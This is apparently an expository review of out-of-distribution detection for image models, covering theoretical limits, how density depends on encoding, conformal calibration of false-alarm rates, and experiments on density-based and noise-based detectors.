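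Garov and Chaudhuri also disprove Fang and colleagues' conjecture that detection is learnable if the collection has a finite VC dimension and contains a rule that makes no errors. In the counterexample, each rule accepts all but one of the numbers from 0 to 1. The VC dimension is only 1, but a learner that sees only accepted numbers cannot find the exception.

They suggest that detectors may succeed in practice because real data and benchmarks have convenient properties, such as a gap between the sources. This is plausible, although their learners are simpler than the detectors in use and they leave the connection to future work. Developers also can't confirm a gap from ID images alone, since nothing in the training set would show that they had assumed the wrong τ.

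Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning*, treat the two-class problem as learning from positive examples only. A hidden rule from a known collection separates inside from outside, and the learner sees only examples from the inside. They restate a 1989 result that a fixed sample size is enough for learning exactly when the regions formed by intersecting finitely many of the rules have a finite VC dimension. Rectangles with sides parallel to the axes meet this condition because their intersections are also rectangles, and the learner can return the smallest rectangle that encloses the sample. Half-planes don't meet it because their intersections include polygons with any number of sides. A learner given examples from both inside and outside could handle either collection.

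Ben-David and colleagues' new results concern learners that must return a rule from the collection itself. Suppose the possible inside regions are {1}, {2} and every set {1, 2, *i*} with *i* ≥ 3. After seeing many 1s and 2s, the learner knows that the region has the form {1, 2, *i*}, but it may never have seen *i*. Any set it chooses will probably include a wrong value. But if it chooses *i* at random from *N* candidates, it accepts any particular outside value with probability at most 1/*N*. They show that some collections can be learned only by a learner that makes random choices.

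### Every score has a blind spot

Even with perfect knowledge of the training distribution, detection still requires assumptions about the outside source. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proves that for any score that gives the same value to many different images, there is an outside source against which its AUROC is 0.5. The earlier example of a picture and its mirror image is a special case of this theorem.

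To construct that source, we group all images by score. Within some groups, we move probability from some images to others, keeping each group's total probability fixed. This changes the distribution of images but not the distribution of scores.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the construction with points in a plane whose two coordinates are independent standard normal values. The density at a point depends only on its distance from the centre. If we move each point along its circle around the centre until its coordinates are equal, its distance stays the same, so a score based on density can't detect the change. But the moved points all lie on one diagonal line, so a score that measured distance from that line would separate them from the original points almost perfectly. The theorem gives each score a source it can't detect, but doesn't produce a single source that no score can detect.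 *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* extends the proof to several outside sources with the same distribution of scores, so the score can't tell them from one another either.

The theorem would not strictly apply to a score that gave every image a different value. But a detector has to turn the score into one of two answers, and *GradPCA* (2025) states a similar limit for that decision. For any fixed detector and training distribution, there is some outside source for which the detector does no better than guessing.

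To avoid this problem, Zhang and colleagues favour specifying which outside sources matter. If we consider only sources that never produce an image the training source could produce, the true density is zero at every outside image and above zero at every ID image, so a check that used the true density would make no errors. *GradPCA* also argues for a definition based on the support, because the practical aim is to find inputs on which the network is likely to fail. This works if the support is known, but Garov and Chaudhuri's result that a lack of overlap is not enough still applies to a learner with a finite sample.

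### Many regions hold 95% of a distribution

Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, also suppose that we know the training density exactly, and they question whether density is the right quantity to use. Developers commonly treat a region that holds, say, 95% of the distribution as normal and flag the rest, but infinitely many regions hold 95%. For a standard normal distribution, we could accept everything between −1.96 and 1.96, everything above −1.64, or everything except values within about 0.063 of zero. All three have a false-alarm rate of 5%. The last flags the values where the training density is highest, yet it would suit the narrow outside source from the previous section, whose values cluster around zero.

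The typical set is also a choice. Zhang and colleagues consider a long string of digits, each 1 with probability 75% and otherwise 0. Typical strings of 100 digits contain about 75 ones. The string of 100 ones is not typical, although it is about 850 billion times as probable as any single string with 75 ones. Replacing one of the typical strings with it gives a set of the same size with a slightly higher total probability, so small size and high probability are not reasons to prefer the typical set.

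Choosing the points with the highest density may seem less arbitrary, because it gives the smallest region that holds 95%. But "smallest" refers to volume, and volume depends on how we write the data down. Suppose *f* is a smooth re-encoding that we can undo, such as a change from a plain scale to a logarithmic one. The density in the new encoding is

$$p_{f(X)}(f(x)) = p_X(x)\,\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}(x)\right|^{-1}$$

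The determinant measures how much *f* stretches the space around *x*. Stretching spreads the same probability over more volume, and so lowers the density.

Suppose a waiting time of *x* minutes has density $e^{-x}$. The density is highest at zero, where it is 1, and at 0.01 minutes it is 0.99. If we record the natural logarithm of the wait instead, we divide the density by the stretching factor, 1/*x*, to get $x e^{-x}$. This is highest at one minute, where it is 0.368. At 0.01 minutes it is 0.0099, or 2.7% of the peak. We could also record each wait as a percentile, the share of waits that are shorter.

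| Wait | Density in minutes, relative to the peak | On a logarithmic scale | On a percentile scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 minutes | 99% | 2.7% | 100% |
| 1 minute | 37% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 minutes | 0.7% | 9.2% | 100% |

Suppose a check flags the 5% of waits with the lowest density. If the density is computed over waits in minutes, the check flags waits longer than 3.0 minutes. If it is computed over the logarithm of the wait, the check flags waits shorter than about 0.042 minutes or longer than about 4.8. The logarithmic check therefore flags a wait of 0.01 minutes but not one of four minutes, and the check in minutes does the reverse. Both checks use the true density, have the same false-alarm rate and receive the same information.

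The percentile scale makes the density the same everywhere. Le Lan and Dinh explain that, under mild conditions, this is possible in any number of dimensions. We replace the first coordinate with its percentile, the second with its percentile among cases with the same first coordinate, and so on. The density is then 1 everywhere, so every point's log-density equals the average and testing for typicality doesn't help.

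We can also choose an encoding that produces any ranking we like. Let *s*(*x*) be the density we want each point to have, which may be any continuous function that stays above some positive number. For a single coordinate, the encoding is

$$z(x) = \int_0^x \frac{p(t)}{s(t)}\,dt$$

This stretches the space by *p*/*s* at each point, so the new density is *p* divided by *p*/*s*, which is *s*. For the waiting times, choosing *s*(*x*) = 1 + *x* gives longer waits a higher density. With several coordinates, changing one of them in this way is enough.

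Requiring the encoded data to follow a familiar distribution, such as a bell curve, doesn't solve the problem either. In two or more dimensions, Le Lan and Dinh can swap an ordinary point and an unusual one without changing the distribution as a whole. They first map the data to a uniform distribution, then twist a small disc that contains both points. The twist rotates the points by half a turn and decreases to zero at the disc's edge. Because it preserves area, the distribution stays uniform, and reversing the first map restores the original distribution with the two points exchanged.

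These encodings have to be chosen deliberately, but the choice between ordinary encodings also affects an image's density. *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* reports that converting 20 CIFAR-10 photographs from red, green and blue values to hue, saturation and brightness shifted their log-densities by 0.18 to 1.76 bits per stored value, depending on the photograph. For comparison, CIFAR-10 and pictures of house numbers differed by an average of 1.07 bits under an earlier density model.

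### Should the answer survive a change of encoding?

Le Lan and Dinh base their argument on a principle of invariance. They hold that, with unlimited data and a perfect model, reversibly re-encoding the data should not change which items a method flags. They compare detection with classification, where a picture of a dog still shows a dog when saved in another file format.

The principle is right if "outside" refers to an image's source, because re-encoding a picture doesn't change which camera took it. Re-encoding doesn't change the likelihood ratio either, since the stretching factor appears in both densities and cancels. The principle is less convincing if "outside" means "unusual", because whether a wait is unusual may depend on the scale used to measure it, and someone who pays for each minute of waiting has a good reason to count in minutes.

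The swap of two points also shows how much the principle demands of a method that uses only the training distribution. If a re-encoding exchanges points A and B but leaves the distribution unchanged, the method must give A, now in B's old position, the answer it gave B before. The principle requires A's answer to stay the same, so A and B must get the same answer, as must every other pair of points inside the region. In the setting of Le Lan and Dinh's proof, where every point has some density, such a method must flag everything or nothing to obey the principle.

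So we can either keep the principle and bring in other information, or drop it and justify an encoding. Either way, we need more than the training distribution. *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric* keeps the principle and bases its scores on how steeply an image's log-density changes as we adjust the model's parameters. The stretching factor doesn't depend on the parameters, so it doesn't affect the scores. The extra information comes from the model's design, which still affects which images count as similar.

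Zhang and colleagues reply that an image outside the support has zero density, and re-encoding can't change that. They think it reasonable to assume that a source of animal and vehicle photographs would never produce a house number, so when a density model gives house numbers a higher density than the photographs, they attribute this to model error. The error needn't be large. Suppose a source produces a million images with equal probability, and a model wrongly gives 1% of its probability to 10,000 outside images, divided equally. Each outside image then gets a probability of 1 in 1,000,000, slightly more than each genuine one, though the average log-probability of genuine images is only 0.01 lower than under a correct model.

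Le Lan and Dinh doubt that the supports are separate, since even the slightest Gaussian noise in either source would make every combination of pixel values possible. They are right mathematically, but noise that almost never turns a truck into a house number creates almost no overlap in probability. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can test the assumption of separate supports. The two explanations are also compatible, because a model can misestimate the density even when its users shouldn't be relying on density in the first place.

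### An encoding is an assumption about the outside source

A developer can answer Le Lan and Dinh by choosing an encoding for a reason and stating that reason. Le Lan and Dinh accept this, but they complain that developers rarely justify the encoding, and they recommend making the prior knowledge behind it explicit.

We can work out what an encoding assumes about outside images. As the previous section explained, flagging low densities is the best test if outside images are spread evenly over the space, and re-encoding changes what "evenly" means. Measuring waits in minutes suits outside waits that are equally likely to fall anywhere between, say, zero and 60 minutes. A logarithmic scale suits outside waits that are as likely to fall between 0.01 and 0.1 minutes as between 1 and 10. If the main worry is a faulty timer that stops almost at once, the logarithmic scale is a sensible choice,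 and other people can examine the reason for it.

Developers can also state the assumption directly by choosing a background density to divide by. The ratio then doesn't depend on the encoding, if we convert both densities. In practice, the dependence can return through how developers build the background. *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric* gives the example of a background made by replacing random pixels with values drawn evenly from the pixel scale. Whether values are evenly spread again depends on the encoding.

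A network's features usually can't be turned back into the original image, so a check based on them can miss some changes. *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) proves that if an image has two independent parts and the training task depends only on the first, a representation that keeps only what the task needs contains no information about the second. For example, suppose a network learns to recognise signs by shape alone, and colour is independent of shape in the training images. Features that keep only what this task needs would omit colour, so no score computed from them could detect a sign in a new colour. Real networks often keep more than they need, so the theorem doesn't show that they miss such changes. But a developer who justifies a check by the features it uses should also say which changes those features preserve.

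## What a calibrated false-alarm rate guarantees

Developers can set a check's false-alarm rate without knowing the outside source. They usually do this by ranking the new image's score among the calibration images' scores, which gives a conformal p-value. The resulting guarantee on the false-alarm rate holds for any network, any score and any number of calibration images. For a single image, no check can guarantee much more without assumptions about the outside source.

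### Ranking a new image among known ones

Suppose the *n* calibration images have scores $S_1, \dots, S_n$, with high scores counting as unusual. The p-value of a new image is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : S_i \ge S_{\text{new}}\}}{n + 1}$$

where # means "the number of". The check flags the image if *p* ≤ α. With 99 calibration images and α = 5%, it flags the new image if no more than four calibration images score at least as high.

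The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that if the new image is ID, all orderings of the *n* + 1 images are equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition. The score must also be fixed before calibration. If the network had trained on the calibration images, it would probably score them as more typical than new ID images.

The guarantee follows from counting, for each of the *n* + 1 images, how many of the *n* + 1 scores are at least as high as its own, including its own. For the new image, this count is (*n* + 1)*p*, so the check flags it if the count is at most *k*, the whole-number part of α(*n* + 1). At most *k* images can have such a low count, because the count for the lowest-scoring of them includes all of them. If the new image is ID, it is equally likely to be any of the *n* + 1 images, so the probability of a false alarm is at most *k*/(*n*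 + 1), which is at most α.

The 1 in the numerator counts the new image itself. If we left it out and divided by *n*, a check with 100 calibration images and α = 5% would flag 5.9% of ID images on average.

The proof doesn't require the score to separate ID images from outside ones. A check that used random numbers as scores would still flag at most 5% of ID images, but it would also catch only about 5% of outside images. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026) make the same distinction in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* between validity, which any fixed score has, and the power to find anomalies, which depends on the score. They also warn that some standard detectors don't qualify for the guarantee because their scoring rule keeps changing after training.

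### What the average hides

The guarantee holds on average over both new images and calibration sets. If many developers each collected their own calibration images, their checks would flag at most 5% of ID images on average. But a developer usually has one calibration set and keeps using it. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2022) considers a company that has acquired an expensive data set and must rely on it. If the set is "unlucky", the company's p-values will be systematically wrong.

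For a continuous score, we can calculate how wrong. Replace each calibration score with the share of all ID images that score higher. If the images are independent draws, these shares are *n* independent values spread evenly between 0 and 1. The check's true false-alarm rate is the *k*-th smallest of them, which follows a known distribution:

$$\text{true rate} \sim \text{Beta}(k,\; n + 1 - k), \qquad \text{SD} = \sqrt{\frac{r(1 - r)}{n + 2}}, \qquad r = \frac{k}{n + 1}$$

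For α = 5%, this gives:

| Calibration images | Standard deviation of the true rate | Chance that the true rate exceeds 6% | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.1 percentage points | 28% | 1/101 |
| 1,000 | 0.7 percentage points | 8% | 1/1,001 |
| 10,000 | 0.2 percentage points | under 0.01% | 1/10,001 |

With 100 calibration images, about one developer in 11 gets a check whose true false-alarm rate is above 8%. The developer can't tell this from the calibration scores, because the same number of them lie beyond the threshold either way, and would need fresh in-distribution images to find out.

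In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024) tested the formula on real images. They divided about 530,000 photographs of house numbers into 53 calibration sets of 10,000 and set α to 10%. For each set, they measured the false-alarm rate on all the other photographs. The 53 rates closely matched the predicted distribution, which has a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points.

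The relative error depends on how many calibration images lie beyond the threshold, which is roughly *n*α. Setting a low false-alarm rate accurately therefore requires a large calibration set. Bates and colleagues point out that even with 1,600 calibration images, a check with α = 1% could well have a true rate above 1.5%. According to the formula, this happens with about 3% of calibration sets.

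Systems that check many images need very low false-alarm rates. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026), a paper on detecting attacks in sensor data, sets α to 0.001. With one reading every ten seconds, that gives a false alarm about every three hours. A camera recording 30 frames a second would produce one about every 33 seconds. At a rate of one in a million, the camera would average one false alarm every nine hours. But no p-value can be smaller than 1/(*n* + 1), so the developer would need 999,999 calibration images. Even then, the threshold would depend only on the most unusual image, and the true rate would have a 14% chance of being more than twice the target. To be 95% sure of meeting the target, the developer would need about three million calibration images.

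### Correcting for an unlucky calibration set

Bates and colleagues adjust the p-values so that they are valid for most individual calibration sets. The user chooses δ, the acceptable chance of getting a set for which the guarantee fails. For *n* random values between 0 and 1, we can find an upper limit for the smallest, another for the second smallest and so on, such that all the limits hold at once with probability at least 1 − δ. The correction replaces a p-value of *i*/(*n* + 1) with the *i*-th limit.

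With 1,000 calibration images and δ = 10%, one version of the correction raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038, and the smallest possible p-value from 0.001 to about 0.0046. With this correction, at least 90% of developers get a check whose true false-alarm rate is at most α. The guarantee holds for every α at once, so developers can choose the threshold after looking at the scores.

To test the correction, Bates and colleagues simulated 100 practitioners. Each had 1,000 points for training, 1,000 for calibration and 100 test sets, in which 10% of the points were outliers. The practitioners aimed to limit the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of false alarms among flagged items, to α = 10%. They used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the *m* p-values in a test set, finds the largest *j* such that the *j*-th smallest is at most α*j*/*m*, and flags the *j* items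 with the smallest p-values.

With ordinary conformal p-values, the false discovery rate averaged at most 10% across the practitioners, but too many of them exceeded that limit. With corrected p-values, at least 90% of the practitioners stayed within it.

The correction can greatly reduce the number of outliers detected. Bates and colleagues also tried it on seven benchmark data sets, with a target FDR of 20%. On credit-card transactions, it reduced the average share of outliers found from 68% to 61%. On handwritten digits, the share fell from 42% to 10%.

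Novello and colleagues used the same idea to correct published results on the OpenOOD benchmark. With δ = 1%, the AUROC of most detectors fell by one to two percentage points. Leading detectors often differ by less than that, but their ranking isn't necessarily arbitrary, because they score the same ID images and chance probably affects them in similar ways. The correction accounts only for the sampling of ID images, not for the choice of outside images, which can matter far more.

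### Small calibration sets

In December 2025, two groups examined small calibration sets for conformal prediction, a related method that gives a set or range of answers intended to contain the right one with a chosen probability. Coverage is the share of cases in which the set or range contains the right answer. It varies between calibration sets in the same way as the share of ID images that a check accepts, so their results also apply to such checks.

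In *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) trained a network to recognise nine types of tissue in microscope images of the colon and calibrated it many times for 90% coverage. With ten images per calibration set, the average coverage was above 90%, as the theory requires, but 19% of the sets gave less than 85%. This shortfall disappeared with 200 images per set. Kladny and colleagues argue that the usual guarantee assumes frequent recalibration with fresh images, whereas a clinic will calibrate once and then treat many patients. They fear that doctors will trust a calibration set that is too small if they hear that the guarantee holds for any sample size.

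Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, work on fast approximations to engineering simulations, such as simulations of airflow over an aircraft. They calculate that with 100 calibration examples and a target of 90%, about 46% of predictors have a true coverage below 90%, and about 10% fall below 86%. They instead choose a minimum coverage and a confidence level, then use the Beta distribution to find a threshold that gives at least that coverage with that confidence.

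For example, a developer may want 95% confidence that a check flags at most 5% of ID images. With 1,000 calibration images, the developer must flag images with *p* ≤ 39/1,001 instead of *p* ≤ 50/1,001. With 100, the cut-off falls from 5/101 to 2/101, so the check flags only 2% of ID images on average and will usually miss more out-of-distribution images. With fewer than 59, the check can meet the requirement only by never flagging anything.

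Based on these figures, a calibration set of a hundred images can support a useful statement about false alarms if the developer accepts a stricter threshold and the misses that come with it. Kladny and colleagues therefore seem too pessimistic when they say that guarantees for a single calibration set become useful only when the set is very large.

### Testing many inputs at once

Conformal p-values from one calibration set are not independent, because an unlucky set shifts all of them in the same direction. Bates and colleagues prove that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure still controls the FDR on average. Other methods fail, including Fisher's method, which assumes independence and multiplies the p-values in a batch to test whether the batch contains any outliers. With a nominal error rate of 5% and a large calibration set, it raises a false alarm about 20.5% of the time if the batch is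 three times as large as the calibration set.

Controlling the FDR does not rule out the base-rate problem, in which nearly all flags are false alarms because outside images are rare. The FDR counts a batch with no flags as having no false alarms. If a camera never sees an outside image, a procedure with a 10% FDR may flag nothing in 90% of batches and something in the other 10%. The procedure then meets its target even though every flag is false.

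A small calibration set also limits what the procedure can detect. With 100 calibration images, 1,000 new images and a target of 10%, it flags either no images or at least 100, because the smallest possible p-value is too large for it to flag fewer. If only five of the new images are outside the training distribution, it will probably flag none, however strange they look.

*Structure-Adaptive Conformal Inference for Large-Scale Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Sun, Sun and Zhao, 2026) uses the fact that outliers often cluster. Its method pairs each new input with a fresh ID example and computes a p-value for each. It then divides both p-values by the same weight, which is larger where outliers seem more common, such as at certain hours of the day. The weight calculation must treat both members of each pair alike.

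If the new input is ID, both members of the pair are equally likely to have the lower result. The method can therefore estimate the number of false alarms below a cut-off by counting the pairs in which the ID example has the lower result and that result is below the cut-off. It adds 1 to this count and divides by the number of new inputs it would flag, then chooses the highest cut-off at which the ratio is at most α. With α = 5%, it flags either nothing or at least 20 inputs.

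Sun and colleagues tested the method on network traffic, with 1,000 attacks among roughly 8,000 to 26,000 harmless records. Attacks were concentrated in certain hours, and using the hour helped find more of them, especially when attacks made up a smaller share of the traffic. A second test used blocks of text and other material from document pages. Neither test shows how much the method would help with photographs. The method also needs as many fresh ID examples as inputs to test.

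For a continuing stream of images, Hennhöfer and colleagues describe a conformal martingale, a running product that grows when small p-values keep arriving. In one version, the product starts at 1 and is multiplied by $0.5/\sqrt{p}$ for each p-value. A p-value of 0.01 multiplies it by 5, and a p-value of 0.5 by about 0.71. If the p-values are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1, the product has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100. With a fixed calibration set, this limit is only approximate, because an unlucky set affects every factor in the product. Like any test of a group, the martingale doesn't identify which images came from outside the training distribution.

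### Misses and particular images

None of these methods limits the miss rate. In tests by Bates and colleagues with a target false discovery rate of 20%, the same procedure found 98% of the outliers in a space shuttle data set and almost none in the ALOI data set.

Developers can limit misses if they have examples of what they need to catch. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) describes a camera-based alarm with a controlled miss rate. The same ranking argument works there, with fires instead of familiar images as the calibration examples, as long as future fires resemble them. It doesn't work for a check that must catch anything unfamiliar, because nobody can collect a representative sample of all unfamiliar images.

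The guarantee also doesn't apply to each kind of ID image separately. Suppose 90% of ID images show daytime scenes and 10% show night scenes. A check that flags 2% of the daytime images and 32% of the night images has an overall false-alarm rate of 5%. *Catching Disguised Transients with ASTRANet* (2026) gives a real example from the classification of astronomical spectra. The nominal false-alarm rate was 5%, but the actual rate was closer to 25% among objects with high anomaly scores.

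A developer can calibrate day and night images separately, which gives each group its own average guarantee. But if 1,000 calibration images are divided among ten conditions, each condition has only about 100, so its true false-alarm rate is more uncertain. Using narrower groups therefore requires more images overall. The narrowest group is a single image, which can't have a false-alarm rate because it is either ID or not.

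### When the calibration images are not representative

If the calibration images come from dry summer days and the car also drives on winter evenings, new images from its operating context are not exchangeable with the calibration images. The guarantee then doesn't cover the false-alarm rate in winter. Hennhöfer and colleagues describe a partial remedy that gives more weight to calibration images typical of the conditions in use. If night scenes make up 20% of the calibration images but 60% of the images in use, each night image gets a weight of 3 and each daytime image 0.5. The developer has to know or estimate these proportions, and ID images must otherwise look the same as before. Weighting can't help with fog if no calibration image contains any.

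Consecutive video frames are often nearly identical, which breaks exchangeability even when the conditions are right. Suppose the 1,000 calibration images are about 33 seconds of video from one drive, and scores vary between drives but hardly within a drive. A new, ordinary drive has a 50% chance of scoring higher than the calibration drive. If it does, nearly all its frames get the smallest possible p-value and are flagged. Averaged over drives, the false-alarm rate is about 50% instead of 5%.

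Some methods drop the assumption of exchangeability, but they give weaker guarantees. *Conformal Anomaly Detection on Spatio-Temporal Observations with Missing Data* (2021), for example, presents a method for data such as traffic flow, but the method controls the false-alarm rate only approximately.

Developers can also calibrate with one random frame from each of 1,000 separate drives. The average guarantee then holds for a random frame from a new drive of the same kind. But the false alarms can still be concentrated in a few drives. If scores hardly vary within a drive, a 5% false-alarm rate means about one drive in 20 has alarms almost throughout and the others have practically none.

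## Experiments that score one image at a time

A calibrated threshold fixes the average false-alarm rate for any score, so a better score is one that detects more outside images. Researchers measure this by fitting a model to one collection of images and testing it on another. They know which collection each image came from, so they can count the errors.

### House numbers with a higher density than the training photographs

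One long-standing method was to fit a density model to the training images and reject any new image with a low density. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) tested this method with Glow, a type of neural network called a normalising flow. A flow converts an image into a list of as many numbers as the image has pixel values, and can convert the list back into the image. Training adjusts the network until the lists from training images resemble random draws from a bell curve. The density of an image is the bell-curve density of its list, multiplied by a factor for how much the network stretches the space around the image.

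A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 assigned higher densities, on average, to images from SVHN, a collection of house numbers photographed from the street, than to new CIFAR-10 photographs. The house numbers averaged 2.39 bits per stored value and the new CIFAR-10 photographs 3.46, where fewer bits mean a higher density. Each image has 3,072 stored values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), so the gap is about 3,300 bits per image, which makes the density of a typical house number roughly 10^994 times as high.

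Two other designs of density model gave the same result, as did other pairs of collections, such as pictures of clothing for training and handwritten digits for testing. The effect isn't symmetric, since a Glow trained on house numbers doesn't give CIFAR-10 photographs a higher density. Pictures of a single flat colour had the highest density, at 0.59 bits.

Nalisnick and colleagues first suspected the stretching factor, which was much larger for house numbers. But when they retrained Glow with a factor that was the same for every image, it still gave house numbers a higher density than CIFAR-10 images. They then derived an approximation for this simpler model, in which the difference in density depends on how widely pixel values vary in each collection. House numbers have about the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 but roughly 18% less total variance, so they lie closer to the centre,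 where the density is higher. As the approximation predicts, making pictures greyer raised their density.

Other groups have replicated the finding many times, and it persists in newer models. Using a flow from 2026, Bomatter and colleagues treated low density as unusual and got an AUROC of 0.105 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, far worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

### The Gaussian explanation

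A correct density can fail in the same way. Suppose each ID image consists of 3,072 independent values from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. As in the earlier example with 10,000 numbers, nearly all images lie at about the same distance from the centre, in this case within 3 of √3,072, which is about 55. The density at the centre is about 10^667 times the density at a typical image.

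Now suppose an outside source has the same centre but 18% less variance, like the house numbers. Its images lie about 50 units from the centre, and their density under the training distribution is typically about 10^120 times that of ID images. Given one image from each source, a check that flags low densities would nearly always rate the ID image as more suspect, even though it uses the exact training density. A typicality check, which flags distances that are too large or too small, would separate the two sources almost perfectly.

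In *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020) showed that this can happen with real pictures. They fitted a multivariate Gaussian to CIFAR-10, without a deep network, and its density had an AUROC of 0.02 against SVHN. The failure therefore doesn't require anything specific to neural networks.

Typicality works only sometimes on photographs, so high-dimensional geometry is not the whole explanation. In tests by Bomatter and colleagues, a single-image typicality check trained on CIFAR-10 had an AUROC of 0.790 against house numbers (SVHN) but 0.421 against CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. In the Gaussian example, all ID images have nearly the same log-density, but CIFAR-10 photographs vary so much that they include both the highest and the lowest densities in the comparison with SVHN. The check therefore flags photographs with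 plain backgrounds before it flags house numbers.

The result also depends on the density model. Wang and colleagues applied the same two-sided check to four models for CIFAR-10 against faces and got AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.77. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, which proposed typicality as a remedy, also reports drastic differences between models on the same pair of collections.

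Li and colleagues also object that "typical" depends on what we choose to measure. In the Gaussian example, the centre is extremely atypical if we measure distance, but perfectly typical if we measure the average of the 3,072 values, because its average is 0. A point where every value is 1 has an ordinary distance of 55, but its average is about 55 standard deviations from the expected value.

### The rival explanation: errors in the fitted density

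Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, who proved that every score has a blind spot, blame the models instead. Training gives a model little information about what density to assign where there are no training images, so it may assign too much. *Bayesian Variational Autoencoders for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) contains an early version of this idea. Many different density models can plausibly fit the same training data, but ordinary training keeps only one, which hides the uncertainty about which is right.

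Training several models and checking where they disagree can reveal random errors. Nalisnick and colleagues trained five Glow models from different random starting points, but averaging their likelihoods barely changed the result. Bomatter and colleagues tried a score that penalises disagreement among five newer flows. Its AUROC against house numbers was only 0.332, because the models disagreed about as much over CIFAR-10 photographs as over house numbers. These experiments are evidence against random errors that differ from one model to the next, but five networks with the same design and training images may still all make the same mistake.

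To measure the error directly, we need images whose true density we know. Wang and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder, a model that generates pictures from short codes, and treated it as the true source. They then trained two other density models on 80,000 of its pictures. For outside images, they set half of each code to zero, which moves the code towards the centre and should produce pictures with a higher density than usual. These pictures did have a higher density under the true source, so a model that also gave them a higher density would be correct, even though it would seem to have failed to detect them as outside images.

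Both trained models also gave the outside pictures higher densities overall. But one, an energy-based model, gave the two groups densities that overlapped much more than the true densities did. Researchers had praised such models for giving house numbers a low density. This experiment suggests a model can look better at detection because its density is wrong.

Li and colleagues found more evidence that accuracy and detection can conflict. They fitted a Gaussian to the features of each ImageNet class, then made the fit worse by gradually replacing the measured spread with an equal spread in every direction. Detection of out-of-distribution images improved at each step. Among flows trained on faces, those that fitted new faces better did not consistently detect CIFAR-10 images better, and detection eventually declined as the fit improved. These results count against a simple version of the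 error explanation, in which better models would solve the problem. They don't refute the explanation, because a model can improve on faces and still be wrong about everything else.

Nobody knows the true density of real photographs, so these experiments can't show how much of the failure comes from geometry and how much from the model's error. The Gaussian example still shows that even with a perfect density model, low density wouldn't reliably indicate that an image comes from outside the training distribution.

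### Turning one image into 3,072 draws

In May 2026, Bomatter and colleagues published Signal in the Noise, the test mentioned earlier that looks for patterns in what should be random noise. It uses a flow but ignores the density. The steps are as follows:

1. Train a flow on ID images. During training, the developers mix each photograph with random noise in varying proportions, and the network learns the direction from the noise to the photograph. Following these directions turns noise into a new picture.
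2. Follow the directions backwards from the image to be tested. This converts its 3,072 pixel values into 3,072 noise values. If the image is ID and the flow is perfect, they are independent draws from a standard bell curve.
3. Test whether the values follow a bell curve. Sort them from smallest to largest and compare them with the spacing that a bell curve predicts.
4. Test whether the values are independent. Break the list into waves of different frequencies and measure the strength of each.
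5. Rank both results among those of calibration images and use the more unusual rank as the score.

The third step uses the Anderson–Darling statistic. If $Z_{(i)}$ is the *i*-th smallest of *D* noise values and Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve below *z*, then

$$S_{AD} = -D - \sum_{i=1}^{D} \frac{2i-1}{D}\Big[\ln \Phi(Z_{(i)}) + \ln\big(1 - \Phi(Z_{(D+1-i)})\big)\Big]$$

This is large if the values have the wrong average, spread or shape. The fourth step divides the standard deviation of the wave strengths by their mean. The ratio is about 1 for pure noise and higher for a repeating pattern such as a checkerboard, which puts most of the strength into a few frequencies.

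Because the score takes the worse of two ranks, it needs its own threshold. If the two ranks were independent, flagging every image in the top 5% on either one would flag 9.75% of ID images. The method therefore uses half of the calibration images to compute the ranks and the other half to set the threshold. In the experiments, the actual false-alarm rate stayed close to the chosen rate.

Bomatter and colleagues prove a much looser bound. With 5,000 calibration images and 95% confidence, it guarantees only that the false-alarm rate is at most 14.6 percentage points above the target. But their method uses only the first half of the images to fix the score, so conformal p-values computed from the second half would give the tighter guarantee described in the previous section.

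Wang and colleagues had tried a simpler version of the idea in 2020. They used a linear formula to predict each pixel value from the ones before it, then scaled the prediction errors to the same spread. For ID images, these errors should be uncorrelated. The test adds up the squared correlations between errors a fixed number of rows apart and treats an image as unusual if the total is high. The table compares AUROCs from the two studies.

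| Trained on | Tested on | Low density (2026 flow) | Typicality (2026 flow) | Signal in the Noise | Linear test from 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.105 | 0.790 | 0.946 | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-10 | Faces | 0.496 | 0.421 | 0.671 | 0.67 |
| Faces | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.688 | 0.910 | 0.90 |
| Faces | House numbers | 0.179 | 0.656 | 0.986 | 0.99 |

Signal in the Noise performs much better than density and typicality, but no better here than a linear formula from six years earlier. Small differences between the studies' results mean little because the studies may have prepared the images differently. Wang and colleagues concluded from their own results that these pairs of datasets differ mainly in low-level texture, which a detector can pick up without any information about what the images show.

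To test whether differences in content could be detected, they compared CIFAR-10 with classes from CIFAR-100 that have no counterpart in it. The two collections come from the same larger set of pictures, so their textures are similar. The linear test's AUROC fell to 0.60, but rose to 0.84 when they applied the test to what a variational autoencoder failed to reconstruct. On artificial pictures with subtler differences in content, no test was consistently best.

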